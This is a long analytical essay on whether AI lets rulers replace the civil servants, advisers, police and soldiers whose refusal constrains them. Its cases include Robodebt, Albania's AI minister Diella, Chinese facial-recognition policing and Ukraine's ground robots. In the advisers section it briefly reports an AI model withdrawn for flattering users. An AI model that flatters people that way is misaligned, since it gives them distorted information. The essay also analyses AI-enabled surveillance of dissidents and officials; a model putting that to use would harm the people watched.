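Before the scheme, staff examined about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves, often by asking employers for payslips. The automated system reached about 20,000 a week. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission, or public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further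 A$475 million in compensation.

The scheme ran for more than four years because most of the harm fell on people who had little power to resist, so its failure does not necessarily show how much a government needs its clerks. A ruler who faces no independent courts could tolerate a much higher error rate than a tax office normally would. An AI agent could also avoid this particular mistake by asking for payslips, as the staff used to.

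Robodebt reduced the staff's power to refuse. Previously, an official who thought a debt was wrong could decline to raise it. Under Robodebt, some front-line employees warned their superiors that the debts were false, but the system kept producing them. Members of the appeals tribunal also ruled against individual debts, but the government did not appeal those decisions, so no higher court ruled on the method and the scheme continued. It collapsed only after people who had received demands took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Last-mile enforcement did not always require a visit from bailiffs either, since the government could take the money from a person's tax refund.

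### Cutting staff before the machines are ready

The United States government cut staff first. Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left that year and 68,000 had joined. That is a net loss of roughly a tenth of the workforce. Many left by accepting offers to resign with several months' pay.

AI took over little of what they did. Besides the AI agents at the IRS and the tool for reviewing regulations, DOGE used AI to look for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that this software read only the beginning of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. The Energy Department had to recall staff it had just dismissed from the agency that manages nuclear weapons. In other areas, the administration accepted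 that the government would do less.

Officials can only threaten a ruler by withholding something he wants, which complicates the refusal test. The US administration closed most of the foreign aid agency, USAID, so a strike by its staff would have achieved part of the administration's aim. Tax collectors and payment engineers have much more leverage.

Russia's digital development minister estimated in Moscow in 2025 that AI could do the jobs of half of all Russian officials, or "maybe slightly more", according to Gunitsky. This is a bolder claim than the UAE's target, which covers services and could be met with every official still in their job. But it is only one minister's estimate of what AI could do, and is poor evidence of what Russian agencies have handed over to it.

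### Watching officials who resist quietly

Most officials who resist do it less openly than Lebryk, by working slowly, losing a file or leaking a plan. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls civil servants a neglected source of democratic resilience and explains that they can resist quietly because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. But states now collect more data on their own employees, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems, so illiberal leaders can find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. If Nagawa is right, officials could lose much of their power to resist well before AI can do their jobs.

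For example, an official who handles 40 deportation files a week might resist by delaying four of them. A supervisor may assume those four were difficult. Software that compares them with thousands of similar files could reveal that this official's delays always help the same kind of person. The ruler would still need the official to process the files, but the official could no longer resist unnoticed.

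The software would also flag many innocent people. Suppose that 1% of 80,000 officials resist in this way, and that the software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 720 resisters and 3,960 loyal officials, so only about 15% of those flagged would be guilty. A ruler who dismissed them all would lose many experienced staff. He might do better to publicize the software, since fear would discourage resistance without any dismissals. Officials may also push back against the monitoring itself, as local governments in China did against a system called Zero Trust.

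Nagawa's argument is strongest for resistance that depends on secrecy. Monitoring is less effective against officials who openly refuse together, except while they are still organising the refusal.

Nagawa proposes updating the laws that protect officials' autonomy so that they cover data. Such laws could, for example, forbid the government to combine personnel files with other records, or give officials the right to see and challenge the evidence against them. The United States partly tested the first idea in 2025, when unions and others used the Privacy Act of 1974 to try to keep DOGE out of records at several agencies, including the office that holds federal employees' files. Even in a country with independent courts, the law protected the records only briefly. A judge granted a temporary ban in March, but an appeals court suspended it in April and overturned it in August.

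In a dictatorship, a right to challenge the evidence would protect people even less, since the ruler can choose the judges. Rules that keep records physically separate might protect them for longer. A new leader could abolish such a rule in a day, but connecting the systems would take months and need the help of the engineers who run them.

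## Advisers and ministers: AI systems given cabinet roles

Ministers and close advisers help a ruler decide what the civil service should do, and some have enough support of their own to remove him. Albania named a chatbot called Diella a minister in September 2025, and the UAE made an AI system an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026.

### The UAE's advisory member

In June 2025, the UAE's prime minister announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet, the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, and a ministerial council that reviews policy, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*. It would support their decisions and analyse them in real time. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* reports that the cabinet had already held successful trials. Abu Dhabi Media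 Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now lists the system as a member of these boards. None of these sources gives an example of its advice or of a decision it changed.

The government has described a second system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, in more detail. On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved the system, which has 32 specialised assistants that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. It also connects new proposals to past cabinet decisions and makes a final recommendation on each, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The people on the ministerial council still do similar work, reviewing policies and sending their own recommendations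 to the cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*. The council also supervises the federal government's use of AI.

The assistants draw their recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources". The government has not announced who approves them. Whoever approves them could influence a recommendation without changing the software, for example by leaving out research that criticises a favoured project.

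At the same meeting the cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with help from AI agents. The announcement is too vague to tell whether the agents would only write up what ministers have agreed, and so replace clerks, or could also issue decisions without a meeting. In the second case, ministers would lose their chance to object. Two weeks later Abu Dhabi's own Executive Council held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

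### Albania's Diella

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. According to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister, he said it would manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption". The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Sokol Hazizaj, a lawyer, told DW that the constitution provides no basis for a minister who is not a person.

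The promised role has since shrunk. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, August 2026) described a plan for Diella to eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, and reported that the government had not fully explained how. In public, Diella has answered questions on the website, appeared at events and addressed parliament from a screen, where it said it was "not here to replace people" (Fortune, 2025). *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes an IT expert who saw no public evidence that Diella could make decisions by itself. Diella nevertheless won an international award for government innovation in February 2026.

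The government also promised 83 AI assistants for members of parliament by the end of 2026. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, they would record sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest replies in debates. Rama's party won 83 seats in 2025. If the assistants go to its members, whoever configures them could influence how the governing party's politicians argue.

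The actor Anila Bisha is suing over the use of her face and voice for Diella. She says that her contract, signed in December 2024, allowed the government to use them only for the website's chatbot, and only for a year. She has asked the court to suspend their use and is seeking €1 million in damages. The government says her claim has no basis.

AKSHI, the agency that runs Diella, faces a more serious case. The agency answers directly to the prime minister's office, according to The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*. In December 2025 a court put senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Prosecutors have investigated 19 of the agency's tenders, worth up to about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They allege that officials chose the winners in advance and inflated the prices. They have charged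 the agency's director and deputy director, but by mid-August they had not indicted anyone. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

If the allegations are true, an AI that evaluated bids might not have stopped the scheme. Prosecutors say the group used threats and violence to make rival companies drop their complaints, and no evaluator could detect this coercion from the bids alone. Officials can also write requirements that only one company meets, and an impartial evaluator would then choose that company.

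Judging by what it has done so far, Diella fails the refusal test, because it could not award contracts if Albania's procurement officials all stopped work.

### Advice and honest information

A ruler relies on close associates to advise him, give him honest information, carry out his orders, and bring their own followers to his side. AI can already supply much of the advice. Current models can compare policies and list the objections to each within minutes, so a ruler whose policy advisers all resigned now would mostly lose their knowledge of people, such as which governor would take a budget cut as an insult.

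An AI adviser may flatter the ruler. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it was too flattering. The ruler's staff could cause the same problem by adjusting the adviser whenever an answer annoyed him.

Human advisers flatter too, often out of fear, and an AI adviser is easier to check for flattery. The ruler can have one copy argue for his plan and another against it. He can also present the plan as a rival's, which is harder to do with a minister, who usually knows whose plan it is. Consulting more copies helps only up to a point. The UAE's 32 assistants, for example, could all make the same mistake if they use the same model and the same approved sources.

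False reports from subordinates are harder to deal with. In 1958 Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests so much that the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain, nearly twice the later estimate of about 200 million. China's leaders took far more grain from the villages than they could spare, and an AI adviser that relied on the same reports would have recommended doing so. Today an AI could check such reports against satellite images of the fields. But satellites cannot show whether a general is loyal, and people who fear punishment hide their opinions from software as they do from informants.

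The people who configure an AI adviser can do more damage than a flatterer, because they choose its sources and instructions and so can affect everything it recommends. They include the engineers who, as Gunitsky warns, can shape what the ruler sees without the palace noticing. A ruler with several human advisers can compare what they tell him. If he replaces them all with one system, he loses that check unless he keeps another source of advice that those people do not control.

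### Orders and followers

Ministers also turn a ruler's wishes into official orders, and sometimes they refuse. In October 1973 US President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the public outrage helped start the impeachment process against Nixon. An AI minister with the legal power to sign the order could have done so in seconds, with no resignations to alert the public. A ruler who controls the legislature could create such a minister with current technology, but he would still need people further down to obey the order.

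A minister's followers are the hardest thing for an AI to replace. In November 2017 Robert Mugabe, who had led Zimbabwe since 1980, dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, who had strong support in the army. The army took control about a week later, the ruling party turned against Mugabe, and Mnangagwa became president before the end of the month. An AI vice-president could have done Mnangagwa's paperwork and perhaps warned Mugabe about the danger, but it would not have won him the support of any soldiers.

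The same is true of clan leaders and party bosses, whom a ruler values mainly for the people who obey them. In the UAE, Dubai's crown prince is minister of defence and the president's brother is minister of the interior. Neither man is likely to lose his post because a machine gives better advice, since these appointments also give the ruling families a share of power. A ruler could do without such associates only if he replaced their followers or won them over himself.

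### The loyalty–competence trade-off

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained in *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011) why a ruler might choose a mediocre adviser. In their model, an enemy of the ruler may try to recruit the adviser to a plot. A competent adviser is better at judging whether the plot would succeed, so he can betray the ruler when it is safe. A mediocre one cannot tell, and stays loyal because he would probably be killed if the plot failed.

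Suppose, as a simplified example, that half of all plots are strong and would succeed with an adviser's help, and the rest are weak and would fail. The adviser gains 10 by joining a successful plot, loses 30 by joining a failed one and gets 0 by staying loyal. A mediocre adviser who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones expects to lose 10 by joining (half of 10 minus half of 30), so he refuses. A competent adviser can tell, so he joins only the strong plots.

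Suppose that good government is worth 100 to the ruler, mediocre government is worth 60, and being overthrown is worth −100. If there is a 20% chance that someone tries to recruit the adviser, a competent adviser overthrows the ruler 10% of the time. The ruler's expected payoff from a competent adviser is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. The table shows his expected payoff for each kind of adviser.

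| Adviser | 20% chance of a plot | 60% chance of a plot |
|---|---|---|
| Competent person | 80 | 40 |
| Mediocre person | 60 | 60 |
| Competent AI that never joins a plot | 100 | 100 |

A secure ruler does best with the competent person, and an insecure ruler does best with the mediocre one. This matches Egorov and Sonin's finding that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to sacrifice competence. The ruler could offer the competent adviser more than 10 to stay loyal, but the offer would work only if the adviser believed that the ruler would survive and keep his promise.

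Gunitsky and Schneier argue that AI could remove this trade-off if it gave rulers capable subordinates with no ambitions of their own. In the example, the insecure ruler gains 40 from switching to AI and the secure ruler gains only 20, so the least secure rulers would have the strongest reason to switch.

The last row of the table assumes that every plot needs the adviser, but plotters who cannot recruit an AI could approach a general or the engineers who maintain the system. AI could even make mediocre ministers more dangerous. A minister could ask a capable assistant how strong the ruler's enemies are, and so gain the judgement that made competent viziers a threat. The ruler would want to read those questions, so a careful minister would use an assistant the ruler could not monitor.

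### What a smaller coalition means for everyone else

*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) uses the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. Ministers, generals and party bosses usually belong to it. Its members come from a larger group, the "selectorate", made up of people who have some say in choosing the ruler and could join a future coalition.

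Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on keeping power. He can give $1 million to each member of a coalition of 1,000, but only $1,000 to each member of a coalition of a million, so with the larger coalition he may win more support by building hospitals and roads that everyone can use. The theory predicts that a ruler who needs fewer supporters will spend less on public goods and more on private rewards. If AI lets him dismiss 900 of his 1,000 supporters, he has even less reason to provide for them or anyone else outside the coalition.

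The remaining 100 might not become more powerful. If the ruler could choose them from 100,000 suitable people, each would have little chance of a place in a rival's coalition, and so good reason to stay loyal. But if only 200 people could run his AI systems, a rival would probably need many of the same people, and the ruler would have to pay them well.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the book's statistical results depended on a flawed way of separating coalition size from democracy in general. The theory's creators ran new tests and maintained that most of their conclusions held. The prediction that outsiders would lose public services is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a ruler who used AI to shrink his coalition.

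Smaller or weaker coalitions might also remove one reason for repression. Kaire (2026) argues in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that rulers who open up their economies often repress outsiders to reassure powerful insiders, who fear losing influence to new rivals. A ruler with weak insiders does not need to reassure them, but he might still repress people for his own reasons, or neglect them instead.

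AI may also change who belongs to the coalition without making it much smaller. Kaire points to China, where Xi Jinping has put a close ally in charge of the commission that oversees science and technology. The state also promotes AI companies that follow Xi's priorities, while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. The people who get rich from the favored companies owe their success to Xi and could give him an alternative base of support against established party elites. Kaire thinks no one knows yet how far this will go.

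## Secret police and street police: East Germany, China and Iran

A ruler needs police to watch people and to use force on them. AI has taken over much more of the surveillance than the use of force. In East Germany, humans did nearly all of both.

### How many people it took to watch East Germany

East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security (Stasi), had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers by 1988, according to BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files after the regime fell. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports the same number of informers for 1989, based on research by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, and notes the earlier estimate of 174,000. CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020) mentions accounts of between 500,000 and two million informers. The higher figures may include everyone who ever informed, a total that Müller-Enbergs put at 620,000.

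East Germany had about 16.4 million people and one full-time Stasi employee for every 180 of them. At the same ratio, China, with 1.4 billion people, would need nearly 8 million employees. Including informers, East Germany had one watcher for every 59 people, and China would need about 24 million watchers to match that.

These ratios are only a rough guide to how many people surveillance required, because some Stasi employees guarded buildings or spied abroad. But much of the surveillance did require many people. Officers opened letters in post offices, listened to telephone calls, secretly searched homes and joined opposition groups under false names.

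This work did not save the government. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) argues that the Stasi neither adequately predicted the revolution nor suppressed it. Its officers shared the Communist Party's ideological blind spots, so they gave the party a distorted picture of society, which encouraged it to resist reform.

Better reports might have led the party to reform earlier, but they would not have helped it control the protests. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities knew the march was coming, since people had been demonstrating there every Monday for weeks, and they had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen. These forces did not shoot, and the demonstrations grew. In December protesters began to occupy the Stasi's offices.

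### What China's police have given to software

China has about 2 million regular police officers, or one for every 700 people. Local governments also hire auxiliaries, who patrol and check documents but have fewer legal powers. Grid workers, a level below the auxiliaries, each cover a small area and report on quarrels, newcomers and possible protests as well as broken street lamps. The government counted about 4.5 million of them in 2020. The political scientist Minxin Pei estimated in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that roughly 1% of the population also served as informants.

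Regular police and grid workers together number about 6.5 million, not far below the 8 million that the East German ratio would require. The comparison is loose, since most of them spend only part of their time on politics, and East Germany had ordinary police too. Still, China has hardly replaced human surveillance with machines. Carrozza and colleagues say the Communist Party's control still rests on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which existed long before the software.

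China also has several hundred million surveillance cameras, by most estimates. No police force could watch that many screens, so using the cameras to track people depends mainly on software. In 2018, one city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province.

Software has taken over several of the Stasi's tasks almost completely. Following one person around the clock used to take a team of officers working in shifts, but phone location data and a network of cameras can now do most of it. Reading letters and listening to calls are now text and speech processing tasks. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that security forces also use AI to search bank records, social media posts and drone footage. It adds that the falling cost of running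 advanced models is making such methods available to governments with much less capacity than China's.

Software could read a population's messages for much less than human readers would cost. Suppose that 1.4 billion people each send 50 messages a day. If a person can check 10,000 items a day, as Chinese content reviewers do, reading them all would take 7 million people, who would cost about $35 billion a year even at $420 a month each. If a message averages 20 tokens and a cheap model costs $1 per million tokens, software could read the same messages for about $500 million a year. The government would also need access to the messages, and somebody would have to act on what the software found.

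Surveillance that needs few people also lets a government forbid things it could never have checked before. China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since mid-2026, forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad. Here AI would add to the state's watchers more than replace them.

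Informers are harder to replace, because they hear what people say when no device is recording. They can also win a group's trust and influence what it does. AI could do some of this online. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that post for months, gain the trust of local activists and get into the private chat groups where they organise protests. Current models can already hold long conversations in character. Activists could keep the personas out by admitting only people they have met in person, but their groups would then grow more slowly.

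### Did facial recognition reduce unrest and police hiring?

The best evidence on whether this technology works for a government is in *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They collected nearly 3 million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and picked out those with facial recognition companies, including about 28,000 for police and other security bodies. They matched these with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. This let them compare each prefecture (an administrative area that usually includes a city and its surroundings) at different times.

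The researchers first tested whether unrest led police to buy AI. When a prefecture's unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the numbers usually vary), its police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both, so the researchers also looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm may keep protesters at home but is unlikely to affect police purchases in other ways. This method gave a larger effect of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

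They then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest by looking at what happened when the weather favoured protest. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would have been misleading, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more facial recognition. A stock of AI one standard deviation larger reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. If the real cause had been a competent local government that liked new technology, those bodies' purchases should have predicted less unrest too.

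Although the study is careful and the weather was random, police did not buy AI at random, and those who bought a lot may have changed their methods in other ways at the same time. The estimate for AI without cameras is also fairly imprecise. The results are consistent with the rise in recorded dissent across China, since protests can increase everywhere but by less in places with more AI.

Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired significantly fewer people a year after buying AI, and that a larger share of those hires worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is some of the only direct evidence that AI has reduced a government's demand for police. The researchers suggest that AI can replace patrol officers, but that departments still need desk officers to analyse what it finds.

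Lower hiring shrinks a police force slowly. If a force of 1,000 loses 40 officers a year to retirement and hires 30 instead of 40, it will still have 900 officers after ten years. The data also predate language models that could do much of the desk officers' analysis. A similar study of purchases since 2023 might find that forces hired fewer desk officers too.

AI does not always save time on police paperwork, though. The US company Axon sells Draft One, which writes police reports from body camera audio. Axon says Draft One saved officers 2.2 million minutes in its first year, or 22 minutes for each of 100,000 reports. Independent researchers found no time saved, although officers felt more efficient, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached similar conclusions in a 2024 trial. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to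 distrust both vendors' figures and officers' impressions.

### Ten real threats in a million people

Police can use facial recognition to find someone they already suspect. Finding an unknown opponent among millions of ordinary people is much harder. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that no improvement in AI will fully solve this problem, because real threats are so rare.

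A system might scan a million people, of whom only ten are real threats, and be right about 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. It would probably catch at least nine of the ten, but it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 people. Only about one in every thousand people flagged would be a real threat.

The police can set a higher threshold so that the system flags fewer people, but then it misses more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Pursuing every alert wastes police time and angers innocent people, but if the police ignore most alerts, they have paid for a system they barely use.

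The ruler could have a second AI review everyone the first one flagged, which would cost little. If the second AI is also 99% accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will clear 9,900 of the 10,000 innocent people, leaving about 100 along with nearly all the real threats. A third such review would leave about one innocent person.

But two AI systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 innocent people look guilty in any record the police have. One might be a historian who reads banned websites for work, and another might share a flat with an activist. Every further review of the same records would flag them again. The table shows how many innocent people would still be flagged if each further review cleared 99% of the others.

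| Number of AI reviews | Independent mistakes | One in five mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,080 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 2,001 | 10,000 |

As with the UAE's 32 cabinet assistants, the two systems are likely to make overlapping mistakes if they use the same model. Using models from different companies would reduce the overlap, but not where the records themselves are misleading. Yang's authoritarian data problem would also remain, because neither model can recover information that frightened people have kept out of the records. Both could also miss a conspirator who is careful enough to leave his phone at home.

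The police need new evidence to make the second review more independent. If the first system reads messages, the second could check bank transfers, or an officer could talk to the historian. A human review may not be very independent either. Salon (2026) reports that US police have arrested scores of people after facial recognition matches and later learned that many of them had been miles from the crime. Before arresting the suspects, the officers could have checked where they had been at the time of the crime. If two people look alike enough for the software to confuse them, an officer who compares their photographs may confuse them too.

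Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that rare threats produce many false alarms at any given error rate. Their claim that no amount of processing power can change this is less convincing, because the error rate can fall. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would flag 100 people in their example instead of 10,000. The harder problem is measuring the error rate. A secret police force rarely learns whether someone it arrested would have joined an uprising, whereas a bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent.

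How much the false alarms hurt a ruler also depends on how many police he has. East Germany had about 5,500 Stasi employees per million people, so 10,000 false alarms would have meant fewer than two per employee. A ruler who had used AI to cut those 5,500 to 100 would have 100 alarms per officer. False alarms are therefore a bigger obstacle to replacing police with AI than to using AI to make a large force more effective.

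A ruler may not care whether most of the people flagged are innocent, particularly if the response takes little effort. He could have software send all 10,000 a warning or stop them from buying train tickets. In 2022, depositors who had lost access to their money at rural banks in Henan province tried to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' Covid health codes red, which barred them from travelling. The officials did not need to send police to anyone's home. But the abuse became a national scandal, and depositors still gathered to protest that July. Anastasopoulos and Lian see such incidents as a reason the public came to distrust the health codes, months before protests against Covid restrictions spread across the country.

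### Iran: the cameras saw and the law still failed

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in September 2022, Iran's government put cameras in the streets to detect women with uncovered hair. When a camera spotted an unveiled woman in a car, police texted the car's owner, and they could impound the cars of repeat offenders. United Nations investigators reported that by 2025 the authorities were also using drones and a phone app through which approved users could report unveiled women in vehicles.

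The technology detected many women, but many kept appearing in public without a headscarf. If a city's cameras recorded 50,000 violations a day and the police had 500 officers who could each handle ten cases a day, 90% of the women would face nothing worse than a text message. Once they noticed this, the messages would frighten them less. More cameras would make things worse for the government by adding to the violations it visibly fails to punish.

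In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) bases a general argument on this gap between seeing and enforcing. AI gives rulers unprecedented powers of surveillance, but they still rely on coercion by people who can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian expects the burdens on rulers to grow in unexpected ways. This could happen, for example, if better detection gives enforcers more work and more orders they might refuse.

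The uprising of January 2026 was a far more serious test. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that millions of people took to the streets across all 31 provinces, in the largest protests since 1979. The cameras did not prevent the uprising, and the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. The death toll is disputed. The government put it at about 3,100, but it may have exceeded 30,000.

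The government's use of foreign militias suggests it was unsure of its own forces, though it may have just needed more men. Foreign fighters are less likely to have relatives or neighbours in the crowd, and rulers used them for this reason long before AI. Gunitsky gives the example of Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who in 2011 paid half a billion dollars to a company run by Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater, to build a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. Foreign troops can also refuse to act, but they are more likely to do so because of pay, danger or orders from their own government than out of sympathy with the protesters.

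In January the cameras could have helped the government identify protesters afterwards, but they could not have cleared a street. If everyone who was prepared to shoot had refused, the government would have been overthrown despite the cameras.

### Can better watching reduce the need for force?

The strongest reply to Lian is that a ruler with good enough surveillance may not need much force. If 50 people are organising a demonstration that would attract 100,000, confronting the crowd might take 10,000 officers, many of whom might refuse to attack it. Arresting the organisers the night before would take only 300 officers, six for each organiser. The ruler could choose those 300 for their loyalty, and none of them would have to fire on a crowd.

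The Chinese results fit this account, because police with more facial recognition faced less unrest when the weather made unrest more likely. Beraja and colleagues suggest that AI helps police identify protesters, track suspicious people in their daily lives and deter others from joining. Fear can also keep people at home without any arrests, as long as they believe the police can identify them. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates never know when a guard is watching. The bluff fails if enough people see that the system makes mistakes or that the police cannot act on most of what it finds.

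Early arrests also fail when a protest has few organisers. In November 2022, demonstrations against Covid restrictions spread across Chinese cities within days of a deadly fire in Ürümqi, Xinjiang. The police had no central group to arrest beforehand. They used phone data and cameras to find participants afterwards, but by early December the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Surveillance may therefore work very well against a party or a union, which has leaders and membership lists, but much less well against millions of people who get angry in the same week.

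AI can also expose enforcers who resist quietly, much as it can expose civil servants who delay files. Software could compare each officer's location, body camera footage and arrests with those of colleagues to show who repeatedly arrives late or fails to find the suspect.

### What police robots and drones can do

Police drones and robots are good for observing a scene and for going where officers would be in danger. Many US police departments send drones to emergency calls to show officers the scene before they arrive. Bloomberg reported that by late 2025 more than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Spot can climb stairs, open doors and carry cameras into a building where someone is armed.

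Patrol robots have had mixed results. In 2023 New York police tested a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station. It could not use the stairs and needed officers to accompany it, and the police withdrew it after a few months. Chinese police have gone further. In Wenzhou in late 2024, officers patrolled with a ball-shaped robot whose developer says it can reach 35 kilometres an hour and fire nets at suspects. A year later the Chinese company UBTech announced a contract to place humanoid robots at border crossings in Guangxi, where they would guide travellers and patrol.

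Police already use machines to apply force. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers who were marching towards Delhi. In Dallas in 2016, police killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a remote-controlled robot. In both cases people operated the machines and could have refused. But a drone pilot does not have to face the crowd, and a commander can replace one reluctant pilot more easily than a line of 200 reluctant officers.

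Machines will probably be able to disperse and kill people before they can arrest people. A drone that drops gas or fires a weapon only has to reach its target. To arrest someone who resists, a robot has to hold them without crushing them, handcuff them, and get them through a crowd and into a vehicle. Humanoid robots are improving quickly, but the robots that police have shown in public mostly patrol, give directions and carry equipment. Armed military drones are further advanced, and a ruler willing to kill large numbers of his own people could use them against a crowd.

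Most rulers would rather arrest protesters than kill them, because they want people to go back to work, and killings can bring more people into the streets or divide the ruler's own supporters. A ruler whose machines could kill but not arrest would lose this milder option when his police refused to help. He could still use software to freeze bank accounts, cut off phones and cancel travel permits. These measures can badly harm a known opponent over several months, but they do not remove a crowd already outside the palace.

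### If the watchers refused, and if the enforcers refused

If all the Stasi's officers and informers had stopped work in 1988, nearly all of its surveillance would have stopped too. A walkout by police analysts in a modern surveillance state would do much less damage. Cameras would still recognise people on a watch list, and software could still read messages and draft reports on anyone it flagged. The government would lose its informers' knowledge and the officers who check doubtful cases, so it would make more mistakes and miss more of what people say in private. A government with good cameras, phone data and current AI probably already passes the refusal test for tracking known opponents, at least for some weeks. It would be less reliable at finding new ones. The power to stop the surveillance would lie mainly with the engineers and the telephone companies, who could switch off the data.

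A refusal by the enforcers would still be disastrous for the ruler. No government is known to have machines that could search thousands of homes, hold the prisoners and clear a capital city without police or soldiers. AI can reduce the number of enforcers a ruler needs on an ordinary night, making it easier to rely on a few hundred hand-picked officers. But in an uprising on the scale of Iran's, he would need many thousands of people willing to use force. If he had to bring some of them from abroad, he would depend on their commanders not to refuse, as he once depended on his own police.

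## Soldiers: Ukraine's drones and ground robots

When the police cannot or will not stop an uprising, a ruler usually turns to the army. Ukraine's army, which has been short of soldiers for much of its war with Russia, has probably handed more of its work to machines than any other. Ukraine is a democracy defending itself against an invasion, and it is automating to save soldiers' lives, not to protect a ruler from soldiers who might refuse orders. But its war is the fullest test so far of which military jobs machines can take over.

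### What the machines do

Flying drones came before ground robots. In 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones. A pilot usually steers each one into its target through a video link. Russia also uses huge numbers of them, and they have made it too dangerous for ordinary vehicles to take supplies to the front or bring the wounded back.

Ukraine therefore turned to ground robots, small vehicles with no one on board. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that the robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. The October figure is about one mission every 85 seconds. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of the year, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*.

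Most of the missions carry supplies. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 300 tons in January 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier, and the brigade says they now carry out all its evacuations of the wounded and dead. If 2% of missions across the whole army were combat, there would have been about 630 combat missions in October.

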